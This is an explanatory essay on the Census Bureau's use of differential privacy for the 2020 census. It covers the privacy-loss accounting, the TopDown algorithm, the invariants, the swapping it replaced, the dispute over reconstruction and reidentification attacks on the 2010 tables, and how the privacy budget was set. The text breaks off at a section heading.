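# Lessons from the census differential privacy dispute for verifying formal guarantees in AI systems

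## What is differential privacy, and how did the 2020 census use it?

Differential privacy is a mathematical standard for publishing statistics about a population while limiting what they reveal about any one person. The US Census Bureau applied it to the 2020 census by adding random noise to nearly all the population counts it published below the state level. The protection comes with a proof, which no one has refuted. People fought over how much privacy loss the Bureau allowed and how much the noise reduced accuracy. The software also had errors. In June 2026 the Department of Commerce, the Bureau's parent department, banned the whole class of methods in an order titled *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026).

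### The legal duty and the uses of the counts

The Bureau has to publish detailed counts while keeping the answers behind them confidential. Title 13 of the US Code, the census statute, requires this confidentiality. Abowd and Hawes (2022), in *Confidentiality Protection in the 2020 US Census of Population and Housing*, quote its central clause, which bars the Bureau from releasing any publication from which a reader could identify "the data furnished by any particular establishment or individual". The Bureau may release summary statistics that do not disclose what a particular respondent reported. The clause does not specify a method or an acceptable level of risk, so the Bureau had to decide both.

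The census's 50 state population totals, which include federally affiliated residents overseas, determine how many seats each state gets in the House of Representatives. States use a much more detailed file, the redistricting data, to draw voting districts at every level of government, and others use it to check those districts for racial discrimination under the Voting Rights Act of 1965. Federal agencies also use census data to allocate at least $675 billion a year, according to *The 2020 Census Disclosure Avoidance System TopDown Algorithm* (Abowd, Ashmead and colleagues, 2022), which also cites an independent estimate of $1.5 trillion.

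Redistricting makes census confidentiality hard to protect. The Bureau publishes its counts before the district lines are drawn, so mapmakers need counts for very small areas that they can combine as they like. The smallest of these areas, the census block, held 29 people on average in 2010. The redistricting file gives every block's population by race and Hispanic origin, both for all residents and for adults only. Across all its products, the Bureau released about 150 billion statistics from the 2010 census, which counted some 309 million people. After its staff reconstructed individual records from a portion of the published tables, the Bureau announced in 2018 that it would replace the protections it had used for three decades.

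### The definition

Differential privacy is a property of a procedure. Nobody can tell from a finished table whether the procedure that produced it has the property, because the definition concerns what the procedure would have done with slightly different data.

Take a randomised procedure M that turns a confidential dataset into published output. Two datasets x and x′ are neighbours if they differ in a single record. M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every pair of neighbours and every set E of possible outputs,

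P(M(x) ∈ E) ≤ e^ε · P(M(x′) ∈ E) + δ

When δ is zero, the inequality caps how much more likely any result can become when one person's record changes. At ε = 0.1 the cap is a factor of 1.11, so an observer learns almost nothing from the output about which of the two datasets produced it. At ε = 1 the factor is 2.7, and at ε = 5 it is 148. Setting ε to zero gives perfect protection but useless statistics, because the output could not depend on the data. The parameter ε is usually called the privacy-loss budget, and a larger budget means weaker protection.

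The parameter δ is the small amount by which the ε bound may fail. Abowd and colleagues illustrate why it has to be very small with a deliberately bad procedure that picks one of N records at random and publishes it in full. This procedure satisfies the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 1/N, though it exposes somebody every time. A sensible δ is therefore well below 1/N. For a population of about 330 million, 1/N is roughly 3 in a billion, and the Bureau quoted its figures at a δ of 1 in 10 billion.

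Two datasets can "differ in a single record" either because one has an extra record or because they are the same size but one record has different contents. The Bureau chose the second definition because it publishes the exact national total, which fixes the number of records. What counts as a record, known as the unit of privacy, is also a choice. In *A Refreshment Stirred, Not Shaken*, Bailie, Gong and Meng (2025) identify the unit in the 2020 census as a person's record after imputation, the step in which the Bureau fills in missing answers with statistical estimates. They count this as one reason the real protection is weaker than the formula alone suggests.

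Differential privacy limits only the additional inference about a person that becomes possible because that person's own answers went into the calculation. The limit holds whatever else the reader knows and however much computing power the reader has. It does not stop inferences from patterns in the population, which are the purpose of having statistics. If the tables show that nearly everyone in Alice's county is over 65, a reader can guess her age bracket, and the guess would be about as good if her record had held something else entirely.

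Two further properties make the definition workable for an agency that publishes billions of numbers.

One is composition, which means that privacy losses add up. If the Bureau releases a table with ε = 0.5 and later releases another from the same records with ε = 0.5, the two together satisfy the definition with ε = 1. Because anyone can calculate this total in advance, the agency can fix a privacy "budget" and divide it among all the tables it intends to publish. Older methods provide no comparable way to total the losses. With suppression, which leaves risky cells blank, a single number from another source can be enough to recover an arbitrarily large share of the missing values.

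Differential privacy is also immune to post-processing. Anyone can round the noisy output, average it or feed it into a model without adding privacy loss, as long as the calculation makes no further use of the confidential data, a condition that matters for the census.

For its accounting the Bureau used a variant called zero-concentrated differential privacy, which has a single parameter, ρ (rho). Instead of capping the probability ratio for each output, it caps a measure of distance between the two whole distributions of outputs, the Rényi divergence D of order α:

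D_α(M(x) ‖ M(x′)) ≤ ρα, for every α > 1

The order α sets how much weight the measure gives to the outputs that best distinguish the two datasets, and the cap rises in proportion to α. Values of ρ add up under composition, as values of ε do. Each value of ρ corresponds to a curve of (ε, δ) pairs that all hold at once. A standard conversion is ε = ρ + 2√(ρ ln(1/δ)), though tighter formulas give somewhat smaller values of ε. For ρ = 1, the standard conversion gives an ε of about 7.8 when δ is 1 in 100,000 and about 10.6 when δ is 1 in 10 billion. A single ε quoted for the 2020 census is therefore one point on a curve, and Abowd and colleagues warn that no single point summarises the curve.

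### The TopDown Algorithm

The Bureau used the TopDown Algorithm for the redistricting data and for the larger demographic file that followed. The algorithm's measurement phase adds the noise, and its estimation phase turns the noisy numbers into tables that look like ordinary census tables.

The algorithm starts from the Census Edited File, the confidential list of every person counted, with gaps filled and errors corrected. For the redistricting data, it sorts people by location and four other characteristics: whether they live in a household or in one of seven types of group quarters (prisons, dormitories, nursing homes and so on), whether they are 18 or older, whether they are Hispanic, and which of 63 combinations of races they reported. These four characteristics have 8 × 2 × 2 × 63 = 2,016 possible combinations. Counting each combination separately in each of the 5.9 million blocks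 where somebody might live gives almost 12 billion cells, most of them empty.

The algorithm then queries this table at six geographic levels: nation, state, county, tract, block group and block. At each level, the queries cover up to eleven groups of counts. These range from a single total to all 2,016 cells, with breakdowns such as race by voting age in between. Policymakers at the Bureau decide how much of the budget each level and each group receives. Each person is counted at every level and in every group, so the privacy losses add up.

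Within a group, though, having more cells does not use more of the privacy budget. The categories do not overlap, so changing one person's record can at most move that person from one cell to another. This changes two counts by one each, a Euclidean distance of √2, whether the group has two cells or 2,016. That distance, called the sensitivity, determines how much noise a given budget requires.

The noise comes from a discrete Gaussian distribution, a bell curve restricted to whole numbers. The probability of drawing the integer y is proportional to exp(−y²/2σ²), where σ sets the spread. A group with sensitivity √2 and a share ρ of the budget requires σ = 1/√ρ. In the production run, the full set of block-level cells had a ρ of about 0.1, so each cell received noise with a σ of about 3.2. The Bureau had earlier tried a different distribution but dropped it because the Gaussian produced fewer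 extreme values for a comparable budget.

This phase produces the noisy measurements. They are right on average, because the noise is as likely to be positive as negative. But some are below zero, and the county figures in a state do not add up to the state figure.

The Bureau publishes a few counts without noise, which it calls invariants. For the redistricting data, these were the total population of each state (with the District of Columbia and Puerto Rico), the number of housing units in each block, and the number and type of occupied group quarters in each block. The state totals are exact because the Constitution requires an "actual Enumeration" for dividing up House seats. Strictly, only the division of seats had to come out unchanged, but the Bureau's policy committee judged exact totals the most transparent way to ensure it. Within each block, the Bureau adds noise to the data about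 residents but not to the housing and group-quarters counts. It already gives similar address counts to local governments so that they can help correct its address list, and it treats those counts as public.

The estimation phase, usually called post-processing, works from the top down. It first finds the set of non-negative national counts closest to the noisy measurements, giving more weight to the more precise ones, and then rounds those counts to whole numbers. With the national figures fixed, it does the same for the states, whose counts must sum to the national figures, then for the counties within each state, and so on down to the blocks. At most levels it estimates total populations before the finer breakdowns, a refinement the Bureau introduced to reduce distortion. Estimating all the counts at once would have been better in principle, but the problem is several orders of magnitude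 too large for current computers.

At the end, the algorithm writes an artificial record for every person, and the Bureau tabulates those records with its ordinary software. The need to produce records shaped the whole design. Software that counts records cannot handle a negative number of people, so the algorithm had to eliminate negative counts.

### A small example

This hypothetical example uses a block group with four blocks and one of the 2,016 kinds of person, non-Hispanic white adults living in households. The previous step has already fixed the number of such adults in the block group at 41, which happens to be the true count. The noise values below are plausible draws for a σ of 3.2.

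| Block | True count | Noise | Noisy measurement | Adjusted count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −4 | −4 | 0 |
| B | 0 | +3 | 3 | 2 |
| C | 5 | +1 | 6 | 5 |
| D | 36 | −1 | 35 | 34 |
| Total | 41 | −1 | 40 | 41 |

Block A cannot stay at −4, so the algorithm raises it to zero. The four blocks now sum to 44, three more than the block group's total, so the algorithm subtracts one person from each of the other three to get the closest fit. The real calculation handles all the categories and several groups of counts together, but the logic is the same. Block B, which might be a row of empty holiday homes, ends up with two adults who do not exist. If B had no housing, the invariants would have kept it at zero.

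An outsider who saw the −4 for block A would learn very little from it. The noise was −4 if no such adult lives there and −5 if one does. The first is about 1.6 times as likely as the second, which is only weak evidence that the block has no such adult. A measurement of −20 would be stronger evidence, with a ratio of about 7.6, and the ratio keeps growing as the noise gets more extreme. No fixed ε can therefore bound the ratio for every draw of Gaussian noise, so the guarantee also needs δ to allow for the very rare extreme draws. The same adult also counts towards measurements at the five higher levels, and the total budget limits what all the measurements together reveal.

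The table also shows where bias comes from. An empty block's count can only err upwards, because the algorithm removes negative draws and keeps positive ones. Since the total is fixed, the algorithm has to lower the counts of blocks with more people to compensate. When Abowd and colleagues ran the production settings on 2010 data, blocks that truly had no residents came out with 2.7 on average. *Day 2 follow-up* (Sexton, 2019), a set of Bureau slides about an early test version, reports that the error from post-processing tends to be much larger than the error from the privacy noise. Later versions reduced the post-processing error. This distinction matters for the argument about accuracy because a good part of the damage came from requiring tables to have no negative counts and to add up to fixed totals, which differential privacy does not require.

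### What the invariants do to the guarantee

Immunity to post-processing holds only if the later steps do not use the confidential data. The estimation phase does not quite meet this condition, because it uses the invariants, which are exact facts from the confidential file. Abowd and colleagues acknowledge that an invariant amounts to an infinite privacy loss for that statistic, and they leave this loss out of their accounting. The Census Bureau's *Disclosure Avoidance and the 2020 Census* (2023), a brief for data users, likewise describes the invariants as a departure from textbook differential privacy.

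It is hard to say how much this matters in practice. An exact state total reveals a resident only to someone who already knows about everyone else in the state, and no such person exists. A block's count of housing units was already more or less public. Still, the textbook theorem does not cover the system that the Bureau ran. *Census TopDown* (2022), an outside study of redistricting, calls the algorithm's overall privacy guarantees poorly understood. Bailie and colleagues later proved that the full procedure satisfies a modified guarantee, which compares only datasets that agree on all the invariants. This guarantee does not protect facts that the invariants themselves reveal.

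Another small gap was the Bureau's review before release. Staff compared the output with the confidential file to look for results that seemed wrong, and a decision to send anything back would have revealed information from the file. Abowd and colleagues concede that this review does not strictly follow formal privacy rules. The reviewers flagged nothing in the redistricting data.

### Why swapping had to stay secret

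The Census Bureau was adding noise to its tables before 2020. Until 1980 it relied on suppression; in 1970, for example, it withheld any table that covered fewer than five households. Users disliked the gaps, and the Bureau came to think that suppression did not protect people well enough, so it moved to swapping for the 1990 census.

Swapping exchanges the records of similar households between places. In 2000 and 2010 the Bureau was more likely to select households that a neighbour might recognise, such as those whose members differed from the rest of a small block. It then exchanged each selected household with one of the same size and number of adults in a nearby area. The total and adult populations of every block therefore stayed exact, while race, age and other characteristics could change. In the terms of the 2020 system, swapping had far more invariants than the TopDown Algorithm.

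The Census Bureau's *Comparing Differential Privacy With Older Disclosure Avoidance Methods* (2021) explains that the Bureau kept confidential the share of households it swapped and details of its matching rules. This secrecy was necessary because swapping protects people by creating doubt about whether a given record is really where it appears to be, and an attacker who knew that the Bureau had moved only a few households in a hundred would have little doubt. The secrecy also prevented honest users from working out how much error swapping had added to their results, so they mostly ignored it. *Evaluating the Impacts of Swapping on the US Decennial Census* (2025) reports that the Bureau has still not released an implementation, so the researchers had to build their own from Bureau publications, court documents and conversations with staff.

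With differential privacy, only the random draws need to stay secret. The guarantee holds even against an attacker who knows the procedure, so the Bureau could publish its source code, the noise distribution and how it divided the privacy budget without weakening the guarantee. Users could then calculate how much noise to expect in any measurement, and critics could argue about the settings, as they soon did.

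Bailie and colleagues show that the contrast is less sharp than the Bureau suggested. They analyse a swapping method that resembles the one used in 2010 and prove that it also satisfies differential privacy, subject to its own invariants. In theory, it could have protected the 2020 census with a smaller privacy budget, but only if the Bureau had published many more numbers exactly. They therefore warn against comparing budgets without looking at what each one leaves out. They could not assess the actual 2010 system because its details are still not fully public. The lack of a proof was thus not inherent in swapping, and secrecy was the more serious obstacle because it kept outsiders from finding out what the method guaranteed.

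The 2020 system remained hard to check even after it was published. The program has more than 78,000 lines of code, depends on a commercial optimisation package, and in production ran on clusters of 8 to 30 rented machines with 96 processor cores each. MGGG, a research group that studies redistricting, knew of no other team outside the Bureau that had worked out how to run it. The National Academies' *Assessing the 2020 Census* (2023) acknowledges that the underlying mathematics is transparent to people trained to read it, but finds that the invariants, the ban on negative counts and the other adaptations leave the full process "translucent at best".

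## Was the privacy risk in earlier censuses real?

The Census Bureau gave up swapping because its own staff had reconstructed individual records from the published 2010 tables and matched many of them to names. Demographers and computer scientists have argued since at least 2018 about whether this exposed a real danger. Much of the argument conflated three questions: whether an outsider can reconstruct the records, whether they can match them to names, and how much of the result anyone could have inferred about a person who had never filled in the form. The evidence that outsiders can reconstruct records is very strong. However, the Bureau's large national totals of people matched to names are little or no better than guessing would produce, much as the critics said. The tables did reveal answers that guessing would have missed, but mainly for people who differ from their neighbours.

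### How tables turn into records

Each count in a published census table gives a linear equation. The unknowns are the numbers of people in a block with each combination of sex, age group, race and Hispanic origin. For example, the count of white women aged 55 to 59 is the sum of the unknowns for every combination that fits that description. If enough tables overlap, often only one set of non-negative whole numbers satisfies all the equations. Listing each combination once for every person who has it then gives a set of individual records.

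*A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census* (Abowd, Adams and colleagues, 2023) works through a block in Jefferson County, Alabama, with 16 residents. The table of sex by age shows exactly one man aged 67 to 69. A separate table, covering only non-Hispanic white residents, also shows one man aged 67 to 69. These must be the same man, so anyone who knows his address and age can look up his race. The other 15 records can be deduced in the same way, and no other list of 16 people fits the tables.

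The final version of the experiment, published in the *Harvard Data Science Review* in 2025, did this for the whole country. The team took 34 of the 180 sets of tables from the 2010 census, with about 5 billion independent counts for inhabited areas, and solved the equations with commercial optimisation software. Most block tables give age in bands, but one gives single years for young people, and combining them yields 38 age groups. Together with sex, race and Hispanic origin, these make 9,576 possible types of person in each block. The tables give the exact number of males and females in each age group, so only race and Hispanic origin remain to be worked out.

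### How many records came back

Muralidhar (2022), in *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack*, objected that a practically infinite number of reconstructions fit the tables and that the Bureau had reported only one. This would be a serious problem if the reconstructions differed much, because an attacker with one of them would have no reason to trust it.

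The Bureau's team answered by calculating the largest share of records on which any two solutions could differ. In 70% of inhabited blocks, home to 97 million people, the share is zero. Across the whole country it is at most 20.1%. The calculation needs only public tables, so an attacker can also use it to find out which blocks were reconstructed exactly. Using more tables strengthens the result. When the team left out two of the 34, the number of people in exactly reconstructed blocks fell to 83 million. But the result holds only for age groups. The block tables do not determine an adult's exact age, and Muralidhar's objection still holds on that point.

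Age also explains why the two sides quoted such different success rates. When the team compared its records with the confidential census file, 91.9% agreed with a real record on block, sex, age group, race and Hispanic origin. Only 46.6% agreed when exact age had to match. An earlier version of the lower figure appeared in the Bureau's 2021 court filings, and critics understandably took it to mean that the method failed more often than it worked.

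Solving the equations recovers the file after swapping, not the original answers. In most places this made little difference, since the two files agreed on 96.4% of records. In blocks with fewer than ten people, which the Bureau had targeted for swapping, they agreed on 74%.

The result exposed an inconsistency in the Bureau's own rules. In 2010 it released individual records only as a 10% sample, and only for areas with at least 100,000 people. It applied no such limits to tables because it assumed that aggregating the data protected people enough. Abowd and Hawes call that assumption provably false, and the experiment supports them, since the tables amounted to a nearly complete file of records for every block. Outsiders can rerun this part because the team published its programs and inputs.

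### Putting names to the records

A rebuilt record has no name, so an attacker needs a second file that lists people's names, addresses, sex and dates of birth. The attacker looks in that file for someone whose block, sex and age match a rebuilt record, then copies the record's race and Hispanic origin to that person's entry. The team counted a re-identification as confirmed if the copied details matched that person's census record.

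The team tried this with two outside files. One combined data the Bureau bought from four commercial vendors between 2009 and 2011. The other came from the census itself and simulated an attacker who already knows everyone's correct address, sex and age. The team also replaced the reconstructed race and Hispanic origin with guesses, to see how much the reconstruction added.

| | Commercial data | Perfect outside data |
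|---|---|---|
| People in the attacker's file | 286.7 million | 276.0 million |
| Linked to a rebuilt record | 166.1 million | 267.8 million |
| Race and Hispanic origin correct | 68.5 million | 208.5 million |
| Share of links correct | 41.2% | 77.9% |
| Share correct when guessing the block's most common answer | 45.9% | 76.6% |
| Share correct when guessing in proportion to the block's answers | 39.9% | 66.3% |

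The commercial data did worse largely because it was of poor quality. Only 37% of its entries agreed with the census on person, block, sex and age group. Better files may have existed in 2010, and the team says better ones certainly existed by 2020.

The Bureau's first published figures were lower. *Shots taken, shots returned regarding the Census' motivation for using differential privacy* (Hullman, 2021) reports them as 52 million confirmed matches with commercial data, or 17% of the population, and about 180 million with perfect data, or 58%. In the final version, the figures are 24% of the commercial file and 76% of the census records that the team could tie to a distinct person. The number of people reported as re-identified therefore depends heavily on what the attacker is assumed to know already.

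### The comparison with guessing

The 2021 figures had no baseline, so Ruggles and Van Riper (2021) estimated one in *The Role of Chance in the Census Bureau Database Reconstruction Experiment*. They simulated 10,000 blocks with realistic sizes and filled them with people drawn at random from the national distribution of age and sex. Then they drew 10,000 new combinations of age and sex and looked for each one in each block. A combination matched someone on the block 52.6% of the time. Assigning everyone the most common race and Hispanic origin on their block is right in 77.8% of cases. Multiplying the two rates gives a baseline of 40.9%, compared with the 46.48% the Bureau had reported.

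Ruggles and Van Riper saw another sign that chance was producing matches. The Bureau's match rate on exact age rose with block size, whereas reconstruction should work best in blocks with few people. A larger block is more likely to contain somebody of any given description. When the Bureau tested extreme swapping by swapping half of all households, the match rate fell only from 44.6% to 42.7%. The Bureau concluded that swapping gave little protection. Ruggles and Van Riper replied that random matches would persist under any amount of swapping.

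The simulation is a rough comparison. Abowd and colleagues point out that it can match one resident to any number of guesses, while their own procedure uses each record only once. Francis (2022), in *A Note on the Misinterpretation of the US Census Re-identification Attack*, tested simple guesses against real 2010 data instead of simulated blocks and reached a similar conclusion.

The Bureau's final results support the critics on the national totals. With commercial data, guessing the most common answer on the block was more accurate than the reconstruction, 45.9% to 41.2%. With perfect data, the reconstruction was more accurate by little more than a percentage point. The 68 million and 208 million confirmed matches therefore cannot be treated as the number of people whose confidentiality was broken by the 2010 tables.

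### People who differ from their neighbours

National totals can hide a privacy leak, though. On a block with nine white residents and one Asian resident, someone who guesses "white" every time is right about nine people and wrong about the one whose race was not obvious. The nine lose little privacy, because a reader could infer their race from their neighbours, but the tenth person's race is in the tables only because that person answered.

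In *An In-Depth Examination of Requirements for Disclosure Risk Assessment*, Jarmin, Abowd and colleagues (2023) argue that the right way to measure disclosure is to compare what an attacker can infer with and without a person's record. Differential privacy is based on this comparison, and so are tests for whether an AI model's training data included a given record. One alternative is absolute risk, which measures how confidently an attacker can infer something after publication. Another measures how far publication changed the attacker's beliefs. Both can count an ordinary finding about a population as a breach. Jarmin and colleagues concede that no measure meets all the requirements they set out.

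Running the comparison exactly would mean deleting each person in turn and redoing the whole census, so Abowd and colleagues used a shortcut. They studied the 3.4 million people whose race and Hispanic origin differed from the most common combination on their block, who were the only person there of their sex and age group, and whose block had just one possible reconstruction. With perfect outside data, the attack linked 2.4 million of them to a reconstructed record and got 95% of those right. Guessing the most common answer was right 2.5% of the time, and guessing in proportion to the block's population was right 20% of the time. With the commercial data, the attack was just as accurate but reached far fewer people, giving 560,000 correct answers in this group.

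This is the Bureau's best evidence, and it shows a real leak, but the 95% needs some care because the team used the confidential answers to decide who differed from the neighbours, which an attacker could not do. An attacker who saw an unusual record in the reconstruction could not be sure whether swapping had put it there. The block-level guesses also ignored names. In a comment under Hullman's post, the redistricting researcher Cory McCartan estimated that adding first and last names would raise the overall success rate of guessing from 78% to around 90%. Names would probably help with some of the people whom block-level guesses get wrong, so the gap between 20% and 95% may overstate what the census added. However, Abowd and colleagues think the true loss could be larger, because an attacker could use more tables than they did.

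Ruggles and Van Riper had already noticed a gap in blocks with fewer than ten people, where their simulation guessed age and sex correctly just 2.6% of the time, while the Bureau matched all the characteristics in just over 20% of cases. They suggested that picking a single year at random from a five-year age band would give about 20%. That explanation is plausible, but it implies that the attack recovered nearly everything except the exact age. In *Response to Hullman's Blog Post*, Ruggles says that the Bureau should probably merge its tiny blocks into larger ones.

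The sides also disagree about how much harm such a leak could do. Ruggles and Van Riper note that the census asks about a few basic characteristics, many of which appear in voter rolls or property records, and they doubt that anyone would go to this much trouble to get them. Abowd and colleagues reply that race was only their test case, and that other 2010 tables could reveal that a couple was in a same-sex marriage, that a child was adopted or that a household had broken the occupancy limit in its lease. They outlined how to add household relationships to the attack but did not carry out that version, so its success rate is unknown.

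### Ranking records by confidence

In *Confidence-Ranked Reconstruction of Census Microdata from Published Statistics*, a separate group of computer scientists (Dick, Dwork and colleagues, 2022) studied how an attacker with an imperfect reconstruction could tell which parts to believe. They start from a random list of people and adjust it until its totals come close to the published tables. They repeat this 100 times with different random choices, then rank each distinct record by how often it appears. If the tables strongly imply a record, most runs should produce it.

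The researchers had no access to the real census records, so they tested the method on artificial ones that the Bureau had made to resemble the 2010 population. They attacked one tract and six blocks in each state, using an ordinary desktop computer. When they left block identifiers out of the tract records, more than 90% of the records in roughly the top half of the attack's ranking matched records in the artificial data. The attack was easily more accurate than guesses based on the population of the county, state or nation. It was less accurate than a much stronger baseline, which used half of a tract's own records to guess the other half, but it beat that baseline when it started from the same half. The tables therefore added information about particular datasets, beyond general patterns in the population.

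Sánchez, Jebreel and colleagues reran the experiment with the original code and counted how many people shared each record (*An examination of the alleged privacy threats of confidence-ranked reconstruction*, 2023). The highest-ranked records were the most common ones, and a record that dozens of people share does not single anybody out. The unique records, about 10% of those in the test blocks, did not rank at the top. The runs also generated between 4 and 48 times as many false types of record as there were real types.

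Dick and colleagues answered that a shared record can still expose the people who share it. If two men match on everything their acquaintances know, and also have the same income, an attacker who recovers the record learns both incomes without having to tell the men apart. Sánchez and colleagues accept this reasoning but say the attacker would also have to rule out the false records, which show other incomes.

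The ranking is good evidence that precise tables leak records, but weaker evidence that an attacker could find the people most at risk. It also doesn't include probabilities, so an attacker can't tell how far down the list to trust it. The Bureau's calculation for exactly solved blocks avoids both problems because it proves that every record in the block is correct, including the rare ones.

### What outsiders could not check

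Anyone can verify the reconstruction, but counting how many names were matched to the right race requires the confidential answers. In 2021 Ron Jarmin, then the Bureau's acting director, wrote that more than half of the matches were wrong and that "an external attacker has no means of confirming them". Ruggles quotes this as an admission that the threat was not real. John Abowd, the Bureau's chief scientist, disagreed with Jarmin, arguing that an attacker could contact a sample of the people and ask. An attacker could estimate the overall success rate this way, though it would be slow and conspicuous. The method did not help critics who wanted to check the Bureau's confirmed matches. The Bureau later let the editor and referees of journals reviewing the work verify the calculations on confidential data.

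The real-world record does not settle much either. According to *It's None of Their Damn Business* (2023), a history of census privacy, there is no documented case of an outsider revealing an identified person's answers from decennial census data. Jarmin and colleagues explain that such a case might never surface, because an attacker exploiting a breach has no reason to announce it and the Bureau's policy is generally not to confirm publicly whether a reported breach was real.

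McCartan complained in 2021 that, because of the same secrecy, only the Bureau could test whether the replacement system stopped the attack, and that it had published no such test. Abowd and colleagues eventually reported one, in which they ran the 2020 system on the 2010 data. Among the most exposed people, the attack's accuracy fell from 95% to 22%, about what guessing in proportion to the block's population would achieve. When they instead swapped 5% of households, accuracy was 97%, and even with half of all households swapped it was 78%. Random matching would not produce accuracy that high in this group, so here the evidence favours the Bureau's view of swapping over the critics'. These results also depend on a file that the public cannot see.

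## How was the privacy-loss budget set, and what did it guarantee?

Differential privacy does not specify how much privacy loss is acceptable, so the Census Bureau had to choose. Its first trial used an ε of 0.25, and its final setting for the 2020 redistricting data was 19.61. Formally, an ε of 19.61 lets the published numbers shift the odds of some fact about a person by a factor of up to about 330 million, which is a very weak limit. In practice, the noise kept the shift far smaller for nearly all inferences. The protection was still looser than the phrase "mathematical guarantee" suggests, and it did not cover the invariants.

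### How the budget grew

The first trial used data from a 2018 rehearsal of the census in Rhode Island. According to the National Academies, the Bureau told users that the budget was too small for the results to be useful and that it was only testing its software. From October 2019, the Bureau ran successive versions of the system on the 2010 census and published the output as "demonstration data" so users could compare it with the 2010 tables they already had.

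| Release | ε for persons | ε for housing units | Sum | Total ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2019 and May 2020 | 4 | 2 | 6 | not used |
| September and November 2020 | 4.0 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 0.1885 |
| April 2021 | 10.3 | 1.9 | 12.2 | 1.095 |
| June 2021 (final setting) | 17.14 | 2.47 | 19.61 | 2.63 |

The U.S. Census Bureau's *Census Bureau Releases Latest Privacy Protection Demonstration Data* (2021) gives 0.5 for housing in every release before April 2021, but Abowd and colleagues and the National Academies both give 2 for the first two. The 4 in the first row and the 4.0 in the second represent different guarantees. The first two releases had a δ of zero, so their ε was a hard cap on privacy loss. From September 2020, the Bureau budgeted in ρ and quoted ε at a δ of 1 in 10 billion.

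The U.S. Census Bureau deliberately kept the privacy-loss budget low in its test releases. Its early 2021 newsletter, *New DAS Phase*, explains that with a constant budget, any gain in accuracy between releases had to come from better post-processing. Users who complained about errors in those releases were therefore judging a budget that the Bureau had not proposed for the census. The Bureau's *Memorandum 2019.25* (2019) had made clear that the choice of ε for the census itself would come later.

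The variance of the noise is inversely proportional to ρ. The final ρ was 14 times the November 2020 figure, so the variance would have fallen by a factor of 14 if every count had kept its share of the budget, but the shares changed. Block-level counts received about half of the persons budget in April 2021 and only 4% in the final setting. Their ρ fell from 0.53 to 0.10 while the total more than doubled, which, as Abowd and colleagues point out, improved the protection of exactly where people live. Most of the increase went to total population and to race by Hispanic origin for block groups and larger areas.

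The figure of 19.61 covers only the redistricting data, the first of several products. The next, the Demographic and Housing Characteristics File (DHC), has far more detail on age, family and housing. The California Department of Finance's *Differential Privacy and Census Data* lists a ρ of 3.65 for persons and 6.14 for housing units in an August 2022 test of this file. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Census Bureau Sets Key Parameters to Protect Privacy in 2020 Census DHC* reports that the final settings, approved that October, increased the budget for several groups of counts, but gives no total.

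*A Sieve-Accelerated Quadrature Method for Exact Privacy Accounting* (Su, Su and Wang, 2026) puts the final ρ for the DHC at 4.9622. That figure probably covers only the person tables, since the housing budget in the test was already higher. The DHC includes the six redistricting tables unchanged, so adding 4.96 to the earlier 2.63 could count some of the privacy loss twice. The Bureau later released more detailed tables by race and tribe from the same records, which added to the privacy loss.

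### Accuracy first, then the smallest budget

The Data Stewardship Executive Policy Committee (DSEP), which the Bureau says consists "solely of senior career executives", made these decisions. Abowd and Hawes recount that when the committee approved the 2010 tables for release, it noted that small blocks posed a real disclosure problem that needed attention in planning for 2020.

According to Abowd and colleagues, DSEP generally set a minimum level of accuracy and asked for the smallest privacy-loss budget that would achieve it. In textbook differential privacy, an agency instead fixes the privacy loss it will tolerate and then gets as much accuracy as it can.

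The main accuracy target came from redistricting. In at least 95% of areas with 500 or more people, the published population share of the largest racial or ethnic group had to be within five percentage points of its share in the census count. If a town of 500 had 300 Hispanic residents, their published share should nearly always fall between 55% and 65%.

Bureau staff searched for the smallest sufficient budget using the 2010 data, because tuning the system on the 2020 answers would have leaked information about them. They took one geographic level at a time, treated the others as exact, and found the smallest ρ that met the target. Then they combined the levels from the nation downwards, raising the budgets in proportion whenever the results missed the target. Every trial had to process the data down to individual blocks, so the search took months. The search ended at a total ρ of 1.095,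 the setting used in the April 2021 release.

Users had until May 28 to comment, and DSEP decided on June 8. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Census Bureau Sets Key Parameters to Protect Privacy in 2020 Census Results* (2021) lists five sets of concerns that the Bureau had addressed: errors in tribal areas, bias between different kinds of places, race and ethnicity statistics, small towns and tracts, and housing occupancy. All five were requests for better data, and the Bureau met them partly by improving the algorithm and partly by raising the budget. It refused a request for nearly perfect block counts because they were incompatible with a working protection system.

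The budget rose from 1.095 to 2.63 because of what demographers and local governments needed. DSEP considered the effect on privacy, but it did not start from a level of risk that it judged acceptable for respondents.

### Three values of ε for the same noise

Any ε quoted for the TopDown Algorithm is converted from ρ, and its value depends on both δ and the conversion formula. For example, with ρ = 2.63 and δ = 10⁻¹⁰, the standard formula, ε = ρ + 2√(ρ ln(1/δ)), gives ε ≈ 18.19.

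A tighter formula searches over the order α of the Rényi divergence for the value that gives the smallest ε:

ε = min over α > 1 of { αρ + [ln(1/δ) + α ln(1 − 1/α) − ln(α − 1)] / (α − 1) }

The minimum ε is 17.43, at an α of about 3.9. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Disclosure Avoidance for the 2020 Census* (2021), a handbook for data users, gives 17.44 for the combined data. Rounding in the published ρ could explain the difference.

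The headline figure of 19.61 comes from converting the persons budget and the housing budget separately and adding the results.

| Method | ε | Worst-case factor, e^ε |
|---|---|---|
| Convert persons and housing separately, then add | 19.61 | 328 million |
| Add the ρ values, then use the standard formula | 18.19 | 80 million |
| Add the ρ values, then use the tighter formula | 17.43 | 37 million |

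Adding after conversion gives a larger number because ε depends mainly on the square root of ρ. The square roots of 2.56 and 0.07 sum to 1.86, while the square root of 2.63 is 1.62. Adding two (ε, δ) guarantees also adds their δ values, so the combined δ is 2 in 10 billion. Abowd and colleagues explain that the Bureau added the ε values in public summaries so that people could compare them with the earlier releases, and they acknowledge that adding the ρ values first is more accurate. All three figures are valid upper bounds on the same privacy loss, but the Bureau announced the loosest one, which made its system look less private than it was.

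The Bureau also switched between conversion formulas. For the April 2021 release, it announced ε values of 10.3 and 1.9, which match the tighter formula. Abowd and colleagues report a combined ε of 11.14 for the same release, which matches the standard formula. They say they avoided the tightest conversion because, with a looser one, δ is an upper bound on the chance that the ε limit fails. The DHC test figures also fit the standard formula, which converts a ρ of 3.65 to an ε of about 22. Comparing that with the 17.14 reported for persons in the redistricting data exaggerates the increase, because the standard formula would have given 17.92 for the redistricting data. An ε published without its δ and conversion formula is therefore hard to compare with other ε values.

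### Could the Bureau have used less noise?

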